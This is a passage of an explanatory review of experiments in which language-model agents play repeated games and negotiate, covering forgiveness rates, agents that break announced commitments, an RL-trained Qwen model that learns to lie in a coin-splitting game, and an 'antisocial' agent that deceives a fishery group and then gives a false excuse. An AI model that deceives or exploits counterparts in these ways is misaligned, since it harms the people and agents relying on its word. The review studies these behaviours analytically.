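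These figures are averages over many opponents and histories, and a model's rates can change with its opponents. GPT-4o-mini's forgiveness rate tripled between two tournaments that had the same payoffs and the same chance of ending but different opponents. In the three-model tournament, the other models and the Bayesian program nearly always continued mutual cooperation, so most of the defections a model met there probably came from Random, which chooses each move by coin toss. A rate measured mainly against random moves is a poor guide to what the model would do against an opponent that defects on purpose.

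Some apparent forgiveness was also inattention. In the sample of explanations, GPT-4o-mini retaliated after 76 per cent of defections when it discussed what its opponent was doing, and never when it didn't. Once, it cooperated just after its opponent had defected, explaining that both sides had cooperated throughout. Such a move can count as forgiveness in the statistics, although the model had misread the record.

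Claude forgave more than GPT-4o-mini and still did better, going from four places to five while GPT-4o-mini fell to three. Few players were in a position to exploit Claude, since Random lost three of its four places after the first phase and the remaining players mostly cooperated with anyone who cooperated with them. Claude's readiness to resume cooperation may also have shortened its conflicts, whereas GPT-4o-mini tended to prolong them by continuing to defect. However, this was a single run, so the two-place difference could be luck.

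### Scripted opponents

In a population, a model's score depends on who else is playing. Other researchers have matched models with one scripted opponent at a time, which makes it easier to see what triggers retaliation.

Fontana and colleagues used opponents that defected at random, at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and repeated each 100-round game 100 times. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. (Their forgiveness score also takes into account whether a model makes peace after the opponent returns to cooperation, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.)

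Since these opponents ignored what the model did, defecting was always the better reply. Against one that defects 30 per cent of the time, steady cooperation averages 2.1 points a round and steady defection averages 3.8. The model cannot know at first that its opponent is random, so some patience is reasonable, but over 100 rounds it loses the model many points. A counterpart could also exploit this patience. If it defected in a quarter of rounds and the model never retaliated, it would average 3.5 points to the model's 2.25.

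GPT-4 is the counterexample. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, it kept defecting after its opponent had defected once. This scores well against an opponent that cooperates from then on. At the usual payoffs, nine rounds of defecting against a cooperator earn 45 points, while nine rounds of mutual cooperation earn 27. The same strategy would score poorly against tit-for-tat, because one accidental defection would lock both players into 1 point a round. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 was hard to exploit by repeated defection, but not that it played well in general.

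Small open models show both kinds of failure. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) matched them for 30 rounds with two extortionate and two generous programs taken from an experiment on people. Models tuned to follow instructions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were often reluctant to retaliate, which made them easy to exploit. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to pursue immediate points and let cooperation collapse. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal, so at least part of their difficulty came from focusing on the short term.

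In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) of Microsoft entered models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies, the largest collection of scripted opponents. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and each pairing ran 20 times. The models did as well as the best classic strategies or better, and Singh and colleagues describe them as nice, quick to retaliate and generous. Their lead grew more slowly against strategies that adapt, which suggests the models' play had patterns an opponent could exploit.

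This is encouraging but hard to rely on. The paper does not name the models, and it measures success partly by matches won, which rewards beating each opponent more than earning points. In one experiment, the opponent switched from cooperation to defection mid-game, and the models' cooperation fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues treat this as successful adjustment, but returning to cooperation with a defector loses points. The paper also contradicts itself, because its introduction describes the models as slower to adapt than humans, but in its results the best model adapted in 3.7 rounds and ten human volunteers took 5.4. An appendix wrongly lists suspicious tit-for-tat as never retaliating, when it answers every defection with another.

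### Asking models for a complete strategy

A match shows how a model responds only to the situations that arise in it. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models what they would do in every situation a player could face if it remembered only the previous round. The team includes Martin Nowak, who ran the early simulations of generous tit-for-tat. They presented each situation to each model 50 times, called the moves L and R, and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

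Four of the five models never cooperated right after an opponent had exploited them. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, did so 13 times in 50, or 26 per cent, which is below the limit of a third for an endless game. The models differed much more after mutual defection, which matters because a persistent defector profits whenever a model tries cooperation again. The last two columns below give the long-run points per round that these answers imply against an opponent that always defects.

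| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Points for always-defect | Points for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 2.72 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 2.18 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

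Claude's strategy is known in the literature as Forgiver. It defects once after being exploited, then offers cooperation again, whatever the other side did in the meantime. A permanent defector therefore alternates between 5 points and 1 point. This averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation, so a selfish counterpart gains nothing by defecting in an endless game. If the match may end after any round, the defector has the advantage because the 5 comes first. With a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, a permanent defector can expect 31.1 points and a cooperator 30. With a 50 per cent chance, the figures are 7.3 and 6.

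Claude kept playing the Forgiver strategy when Pal and colleagues raised the chance of a match ending after each round to 50 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, one of the defecting models, also did not adjust to the shorter matches. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the expected match got shorter, but not by enough to remove a selfish opponent's incentive to defect.

With two rounds of history instead of one, Claude became more cautious and defected if its opponent had exploited it two rounds earlier. Llama became less cautious and cooperated unless it had been exploited twice in a row. This is close to tit-for-two-tats, the strategy that Tester exploited.

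Pal and colleagues then entered the strategies in tournaments against one another under fifteen sets of conditions. Claude's won in twelve of them, or eleven when strategies did not play against copies of themselves. The only entrants were the five models' own strategies, nearly all of which cooperate with a cooperator, so the tournaments seldom tested Forgiver's weakness, which is that it keeps returning to cooperation with a permanent defector.

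The models also played ten-round matches against each other. When they knew that the tenth round was the last, GPT-5 always defected in it and the other four never did, so GPT-5 beat each of them 32–27. The other four could have scored a point or two more in every match by defecting in the last round.

One added sentence in the prompt could change a model's strategy completely. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected. When told to accumulate many points but not to exploit, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated unconditionally, which would let any defector exploit them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that models' strategies also shift with the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. A principal who changes a model's instructions therefore can't assume that its forgiveness rate will stay the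 same.

### Strategies written as programs

A model can also write its strategy in advance for a computer to carry out. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each prompt style. GPT-4o turned the strategies into code, and the programs played 1,000-round matches. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

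The table gives average points per round under the plainest prompt. In each row, the same model wrote both the aggressive and the cooperative strategies.

| Model | Aggressive strategy, against a cooperative one | Cooperative strategy, against an aggressive one | Cooperative strategies, against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |
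| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08 | 1.07 | 3.00 |

Models given a cooperative instruction mostly wrote reciprocal strategies that resembled tit-for-tat. Only GPT-4o's cooperative strategies lost noticeably to aggressive ones, and even then the aggressive strategies would have earned more by cooperating. In a tournament with eleven programs written by people, the two older models' cooperative and neutral strategies did well, while their aggressive strategies did poorly.

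The result depends somewhat on the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash first read the game as a story, for example about a trade negotiation, its cooperative strategies earned 0.99 points a round against its aggressive ones, which earned 1.80. The gap was similar after it criticised and rewrote its own strategies. But for every model and prompt Zúñiga Bolívar tried, cooperative strategies earned more from each other than aggressive strategies earned from them.

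Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies, many of which took both players' running totals into account, were hard to exploit but vulnerable to mistakes. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the score for pairs of these strategies fell by almost a third, from 2.99 points a round to 2.07. The score for pairs of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only to 2.62.

Both studies then let populations of twelve players evolve. At each step, one player is copied with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. This continues until all twelve have the same attitude. When the attitudes started in equal numbers and players made no mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude did for the other two.

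Aggressive strategies did better in hostile conditions. When they started with eight of the twelve places and moves could go wrong, they took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. With that start, they would take over in 67 per cent of runs by chance alone. They exceeded that rate for only three of the twelve combinations, two of which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they never exceeded it when moves could not go wrong.

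Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a later study by the original experiment's team simulated hundreds of agents that copy one another's behaviour and found that newer models made outcomes worse. Nobody has established whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the disagreement.

Models seem much less soft when they write their strategy in advance than when they choose move by move. A program carries out a written rule to retaliate every time, whatever the opponent says and however long the history gets. The comparison isn't clean, because the experimenters told each model which attitude to adopt, and the aggressive strategies were general-purpose rather than designed to beat a particular opponent.

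### Newer models

By spring 2026, the contrast between trusting OpenAI models and ruthless Google models no longer held. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who chose a delegate by its maker's reputation from the 2025 tournaments could easily have got the opposite of the behaviour they wanted.

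High forgiveness rates had mostly disappeared too. These are some of Affonso's figures for how often a model cooperated after its opponent's previous move:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

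The rates are not strictly comparable with Payne and Alloui-Cros's, because Affonso counts different rounds and pools ten cooperation games. The largest models also played each opponent only once per game. Still, the drop from Claude 3 Haiku's 63 per cent, or 40 per cent after mutual defection, to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4 per cent is probably too large for the different measures to explain.

Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 cooperated more often with opponents that had just defected than with those that had just cooperated. Any counterpart that noticed this would have a reason to defect. But when Pal and colleagues gave the same model their hypothetical situations, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. At least one of these results must depend a good deal on the experimental setup.

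At least one newer model still cooperates when the other side can no longer retaliate. In the tenth and last round of Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in most of the earlier rounds, never did. Each time Opus cooperates in that round, it loses 1 or 2 points, depending on its opponent's move. The loss is minor over ten rounds, but the same habit eliminated GPT-4o-mini when most matches lasted only one round. The tournaments with newer models did not repeat that condition, so it is unclear how Opus would fare among strangers who seldom meet twice.

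## Opponents that learn, lie or free-ride

The opponents in the tournaments did not look for weaknesses. The scripted programs followed fixed rules, and most of the models played as they would against anyone. A counterpart with money at stake would try several approaches and repeat whatever worked. It might also promise one thing and do another. A model that loses little to an opponent that always defects could still lose a great deal to a counterpart like that.

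### A coin game with messages

The coin game in which a model accepted that scissors beats rock is called Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues designed it so that an opponent could learn to use messages as well as moves. A game lasts ten rounds, and each round has ten coins to divide:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.
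2. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie. The players alternate in who writes first.
3. Both players state, at the same moment, how many coins they want to keep.
4. If the claims add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. If not, they share the coins in proportion to their claims.
5. Both players see the hands and the claims, and the next round begins.

These are the points from a single round:

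| What happens | Player with the winning hand | Player with the losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest, and the winning hand takes all the coins | 100 | 0 |
| Both claim all ten coins | 50 | 5 |
| The losing hand poses as the winning one and takes all the coins | 0 | 10 |

Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so honest players average 50 points a round each and greedy ones 27.5. If its opponent always believed it, a liar would take every coin and average 55 points, only 5 more than with honest play, while the opponent would get nothing.

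### How a small model learned to win

Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model from Alibaba, with 7 billion parameters, to play against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and training then makes the choices that scored well more likely. To reduce the influence of luck, they compared each game only with others that had the same random deal.

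The small model played badly at first. On average over three training runs, it took about 50 steps, or 3,200 games, to pull ahead, and its lead kept growing after that. Each run took about 56 hours on one H100, a processor anyone can rent. In the single run against GPT-5 nano, the exploitation began about 100 steps later. That run also took about 56 hours and cost about $300 in access fees.

The attack therefore took few resources, but it needed thousands of practice games against the target delegate. An attacker can easily play that many if the delegate is a public model with a known prompt. Doing so would be harder if the delegate limited how often a stranger could negotiate with it.

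Both victims ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model reason only briefly before it answers, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to beat a larger one, but it doesn't show whether the same training would work against the best current models.

### Kind or misled

A lie about the hands cannot hurt a purely selfish player, who claims all ten coins whichever hand it holds because claiming fewer never earns more in a single round. GPT-OSS-120B lost coins because it was willing to give them to whichever player valued them more and was wrong about which player that was. That willingness is good policy with an honest partner.

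The mistake looks more like inattention than kindness, because the victim could have checked the claim about scissors against a well-known rule. In an example from Piche and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning focused on arithmetic and did not address the possibility that its opponent was deceiving it.

Both players see the real hands after every round, so a reciprocator that had lost coins to a lie would have limited the damage by claiming all ten in the next round. GPT-OSS-120B also failed to retaliate effectively, since it kept losing on average over ten-round games. It may have been too forgiving, or it may never have compared the revealed hands with the earlier message. Running the model at high reasoning effort would help to separate these explanations, but the published tests used only the low setting.

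### Training an agent to reciprocate

When both agents learn by ordinary reinforcement learning in games like this, they tend to become greedy. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a method some of them had earlier developed for small neural networks.

An advantage, in this sense, is how much better a player's score turned out after a move than it did in comparable games. Call the agent's own advantage in round t A₁(t) and its opponent's A₂(t). Ordinary training makes a move more or less likely in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

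**A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]**

The bracket measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds. Because γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more. A₂(t) measures how much the agent's present move helps the opponent, and β sets the strength of the whole extra term. The sign of the term depends on both factors:

| The agent's recent rounds | Effect on moves that help the opponent | Effect on moves that hurt the opponent |
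|---|---|---|
| Went well | More likely | Less likely |
| Went badly | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and only the previous round matters. If the agent cooperates now, it loses 1 point and the opponent gains 4. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.24. The total is −1 + 3.24 = 2.24, so training makes cooperation more likely despite the lost point. If the previous round's advantage was −2, the total is −4.24, and training makes cooperation less likely.

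The formula follows from assuming that the opponent favours whatever earns it the most reward. An agent can influence such an opponent by leaving it better off after good behaviour and worse off after bad behaviour. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody writes that rule into the agent. In one sample game, the trained agent claimed coins greedily in round 7, after its opponent had done so, and was sharing again in round 9, once the opponent had resumed cooperating.

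Piche and colleagues then froze the agents they had trained this way and trained new Qwen opponents against them, as they had against GPT-OSS-120B. On average over eight runs, these opponents found no profitable way to exploit the agents and learned to cooperate. But the opponents were small models from the same family as the agents, so a stronger or more inventive adversary might still find a weakness.

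The method needs both players' rewards during training, which a simulation can provide. The finished agent plays with only its own hand and the public record. A bigger problem is that training often fails. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with agents that always defected. In these runs, the probabilities used by the training program drifted from those the model used to generate text. The updates became unreliable, and the model stopped following the required answer format.

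Training also failed on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, though they used the Qwen settings unchanged. If β, the weight on the extra term, is too low, agents turn greedy, and if it is too high, an agent can increase the term by doing badly itself.

Telling a model to play tit-for-tat was not an adequate substitute for training. An untrained Qwen model given this instruction followed it in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not cooperate robustly in Trust-and-Split, where it also had to judge whether the other player had lied. Learning to influence an opponent can also be harmful. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a related method from 2025, whose agents steered other models into outcomes where the agents could exploit them.

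### Broken announcements

The small Qwen model learned to lie because lying earned it points, but other models break their word without that training. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group in turn, and then made its real choice in private. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5.

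The agents were free to break their announcements, and were instructed in their prompts to maximise their own outcome. The next table covers groups of five agents that all ran the same model. It gives the share of announcements the agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaks they had already described in their private plans.

| Game | Temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
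|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Order an expensive meal when the group splits the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if under half the group goes | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing commons | Catch more than a fair share from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Leave a small sacrifice to somebody else | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
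| Public goods | Keep tokens that would earn more for the group in a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | Save effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude never broke its word in the weakest-link game but did so most of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. In 13 of the 17 combinations with any broken announcements, the agents had planned most of the breaks. The evidence for planning comes from what the models wrote, which may not reflect what drove their choices. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

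A broken announcement doesn't always hurt anyone. In the diner's dilemma, an expensive meal gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Everyone gets 3 points if all five order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 agents announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one in nearly every round, so their groups averaged 2. Llama agents also broke almost every announcement, but they cooperated by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one, and they averaged 2.99.

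Agents also did the opposite, becoming honest without becoming cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. Its score stayed at 2 because it had started announcing the expensive meals it ordered. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5 while all five agents kept ordering expensive meals. A counterpart's record of keeping its word is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cooperate.

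### What a lone cooperator loses

Mixed groups show what happens when a model that tends to order cheap meals joins four that don't. These are the average points per round in the diner's dilemma:

| Group | Llama's place in the order of announcements | Llama | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| One Llama, four Claude | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |
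| One Llama, four Claude | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 |

If four agents order expensive meals, the fifth scores 2 points by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering a cheap one. Each cheap meal therefore lowers its own score by 3.8 points, and it raises each of the others' scores by 1.2. When Llama announced first, the scores are consistent with the others always ordering expensive meals and Llama ordering cheap ones in 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. Llama scored about 1.2 points a round less in the GPT-5.2 group, and about 2 less in the Claude group, than it would have by always ordering expensive meals.

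Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as non-binding. This explanation may fit the games with GPT-5.2, which misled the group 79 per cent of the time when Llama announced first.

This explanation fits the games with Claude badly. Claude misled the group only 14 per cent of the time in the same position, yet Llama lost more to Claude than to GPT-5.2. The explanation also predicts that Llama's orders would match Claude's announcements more often than Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements, but the rates were 55 and 80 per cent respectively. In the all-Llama groups, the agents rated their trust in one another at about 1 out of 5 and still ordered cheap meals. Llama seems to have ordered cheaply out of habit, whether or not it believed the other agents. The Claude agents could free-ride on that habit,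 and they mostly did so openly.

The losses also depended on who else was in the group. When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 points and the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 1.53. Shi and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Two Llama agents grouped with three Claude agents still lost heavily.

The bar game also shows how a payoff gap can mislead. Going out earns 10 points if fewer than half the group goes and −5 otherwise, while staying at home earns nothing. One Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 8.55 when it announced last, and the Llama agents averaged 0.04. (The paper's text puts the gaps in this game below 0.40, which its own results contradict.) But all-Llama groups also earn almost nothing, because their members stay at home. Claude took an opportunity the others left unused, so its lead did not reduce their payoffs.

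### One antisocial agent in a fishery

Free-riding does more damage when it destroys something the whole group depends on. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* with versions of Qwen3-32B that they had trained on about 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. People mostly use AI assistants to help others in the "prosocial" set and to exploit others in the "antisocial" set. The researchers did not train the models themselves to behave in either way.

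Five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and discussed what to do next. The remaining fish then doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills, so the group can fish at that rate indefinitely. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own long-term income over twelve months.

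| Group | Groups that reached month 12 | Average months | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 112.6 tons |
| Four ordinary, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 108.6 tons |
| Four ordinary, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 33.8 tons |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 81.7 tons |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20.2 tons |

The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each ordinary agent took 10. That month, in every run, it wrote a private plan to mislead the others. When it promised to limit its catch, its next catch exceeded the limit 82 per cent of the time.

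In one run, an antisocial agent called Luke took 25 tons in the first month. When two of the others objected, Luke proposed a limit of 15 tons each. They all accepted, even though the lake had recovered to only 70 tons and five catches of 15 would have emptied it. Luke privately chose 25 again, and the group caught all the remaining fish that month. Luke then called the catch "a miscalculation on my part, not a rejection of our agreement", although the prompt for that reply included a record of the decision to take 25. Two of the ordinary agents believed this false excuse and thanked Luke for being honest.

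Retaliation is a weaker defence in the fishery than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it reduces the defector's score. The agents had no way to exclude or fine an overfisher, so they could punish one only by catching more themselves, which hurts everyone. If they tolerate the overfishing instead, they have to catch much less to sustain the lake. Suppose one agent takes 23 tons and the other four take 10 each, and the lake recovers to 74 tons. To keep it there while the first agent goes on taking 23, the others would have to cut their catches to about 3.5 tons each.

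The antisocial agent also harmed itself. The inequality in catches that Kumar and colleagues report for each group implies that the antisocial agent got roughly 60 tons and each of the others about 27. As one of five ordinary agents, it could have got about 113 tons. Its selfish play was therefore also poor play, since it had been instructed to maximise its long-term income. The ordinary agents' losses were mostly fish that nobody caught.

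Two further tests help narrow down the cause. The antisocial documents had the same effect when rewritten to leave out how AI assistants behave, and again none of the 15 groups lasted the year. When the odd agent was instead given documents about misbehaving AI systems, 5 of 15 groups survived. In a repeat with an OLMo model, replacing one agent had a similar effect, but the comparison is less clear because that model's ordinary groups collapsed half the time.

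### Groups made up only of prosocial agents

In the fishery, groups of five prosocial agents surprisingly did worse than groups of five ordinary ones. Only 6 of the 15 prosocial groups lasted the year, even though none had an antisocial member, and one of those six emptied the lake in the final month.

Kumar and colleagues do not establish why this happened, but they report that negotiation made up 36 per cent of the prosocial groups' discussion, compared with 79 per cent in the ordinary groups. Prosocial agents also took more than a sustainable share in 28 per cent of their monthly decisions, compared with 15 per cent for ordinary agents. Greed seems an unlikely explanation, because a single prosocial agent among four ordinary ones closely matched their catches. That agent may have relied on the others to set and defend a limit, and an all-prosocial group would have had no one to do so.

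The result may also have a technical explanation. After training on the invented documents, some models produced article-like text or answers that the simulation could not parse. Kumar and colleagues gave every model extra training to fix this, but some failures remained, and a few unreadable answers could disrupt a fishery. The result is therefore weak evidence that prosocial beliefs themselves damage cooperation, but it does show that a model with favourable beliefs about people may still fail to manage a shared resource.

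A prosocial model may also be easier to exploit. In a separate test, models received $10 and could send some of it to another person, who received triple that amount and decided how much to return. After reading a record of ten exchanges in which that person had returned little, the prosocial models still sent $4.30 on average, while the antisocial ones sent 8 cents. Both groups sent nothing when the record covered only the first three exchanges. The prosocial models' greater generosity after ten exchanges is hard to explain as a considered decision to forgive, because the other seven showed the same exploitative pattern.

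## Negotiation experiments with manipulative or hard-bargaining agents

Experiments have found that language-model agents negotiating prices sometimes concede too easily and sometimes demand too much, and that the same model can have both faults. An agent that concedes too easily gives most of the surplus to the other side and may even agree to pay more than its principal can afford, while one that demands too much gets no deal.

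### A bottle of cologne

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over Amazon products, including a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's reservation price, the most it should pay, was its budget of $56. The seller's, the least it should accept, was its cost of $23.24. Neither knew the other's reservation price. The surplus was therefore $32.76, and each dollar added to the price moved a dollar of it from the buyer to the seller.

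The buyer, a mid-sized Qwen model, opened at $50 for the cologne. The seller called that too low and asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, said this was its maximum budget, and got the cologne at that price. After a single refusal, it had given up the $6 of surplus it would have kept at $50. The seller's private notes show that it already considered $50 profitable and refused only to see if it could get more. The buyer's notes also wrongly describe $60 as within its $56 budget.

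After training, the same model opened at $10. The seller refused and said it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, then $30, and falsely claimed that it could go no higher. The seller accepted, giving the buyer $26 of the surplus, or 79 per cent. This time the seller conceded too early, by naming $30 before the buyer had made a serious offer.

### A buyer trained on price

The training rewarded good prices instead of answers that people liked. For each deal, the buyer scored

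**(budget − price) / (budget − cost)**

which is 1 if it gets the whole surplus and 0 if it pays its whole budget. It scored 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget, which also ended the negotiation. For some products the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so the best the buyer could do was walk away.

The buyer trained in about 31,000 practice negotiations against a seller that was an untrained copy of the same model. It first learned to open very low. The seller then refused so often that the buyer closed fewer deals, and the buyer raised its opening offers a little. Later it lowered them again and still closed about 90 per cent of the possible deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this last step to better persuasion, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the buyer's words from that of its offers.

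They then tested several buyers on 128 new products, again with the untrained Qwen model as the seller:

| Buyer | Deals closed | Share of surplus kept in those deals | Negotiations with an offer above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% | 37% | 0.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 16% | 15.6% |

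Against this seller, the stronger untrained models closed nearly all their deals and stayed within budget, but they paid more than they needed to. GPT-5.4's 44 per cent of the surplus is close to an even split, and it looks poor mainly because the trained buyer did so much better. The seller's failure is more striking. It was an ordinary chat model told to get the highest price it could, and it kept only 16 per cent of the surplus against the trained buyer.

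A stronger seller resisted better but still lost a lot. When GPT-5.4 with high reasoning was the seller, a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 per cent of deals and averaged a score of 0.18. The trained buyer closed only 75 per cent but averaged 0.41. These figures imply that the seller's average share of the surplus fell from about 73 per cent to about 34 per cent. Of that 39-point drop, roughly 23 points went to the buyer and the other 16 were lost to failed deals. The trained buyer had never practised against GPT-5.4, so an exploiter doesn't always need access to its target beforehand.

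### Begging, insults and refusal

Liu and colleagues also changed the seller's manner by adding a short paragraph to its instructions. One version begged desperately for a better price, another insulted and threatened the buyer, and an "unyielding" version refused almost every offer. The scores below are averages over all negotiations, including failed ones.

| Seller | Trained buyer: deals, score | GPT-5.4, high reasoning: deals, score | Untrained Qwen3-30B: deals, offers above budget |
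|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92%, 0.77 | 92%, 0.40 | 73%, 10% |
| Begging | 77%, 0.70 | 89%, 0.38 | 59%, 8% |
| Insulting | 73%, 0.50 | 64%, 0.23 | 35%, 19% |
| Unyielding | 40%, 0.12 | 7%, 0.03 | 1%, 37% |

(The paper reports GPT-5.4's results against the last two sellers twice, with different numbers. The other set gives scores of 0.13 and −0.001, which does not change the ranking.)

The paper attributes the models' poor results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". This seems wrong for GPT-5.4, whose scores against the begging seller and the ordinary seller differed by less than the margin of error. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 lost slightly more, but they also closed fewer deals, so empathy may not be the reason.

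Insults lowered GPT-5.4's surplus mainly by preventing deals. The trained buyer kept 50.1 per cent of the surplus against the insulting seller, a figure that appears to count failed negotiations as zero. If so, in the deals they each closed, the trained buyer kept about 68 per cent and GPT-5.4 about 37 per cent.

GPT-5.4 scored near zero against the unyielding seller almost entirely because it failed to reach deals. It never went over budget, and in the few deals it made, it kept about half the surplus. The trained buyer kept only about a third of the surplus in its deals but made six times as many. Part of the trained buyer's advantage here therefore came from conceding more, although GPT-5.4's few deals may have been the easiest ones.

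Weaker models failed more dangerously. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 37 per cent of negotiations with the insulting seller and 52 per cent with the unyielding one. The simulation stopped those negotiations before any sale, but a real seller could have accepted the offer, and the principal would have had to pay.

These sellers had fixed instructions and met each buyer once, so a buyer gained nothing by holding out for a better price than the seller would give. Holding out is equally futile against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed.

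### What warmth and dominance earn

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, for which hundreds of entrants wrote their own agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts had several open terms, so both sides could gain by conceding the terms that mattered less to them. Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where most of the researchers worked.

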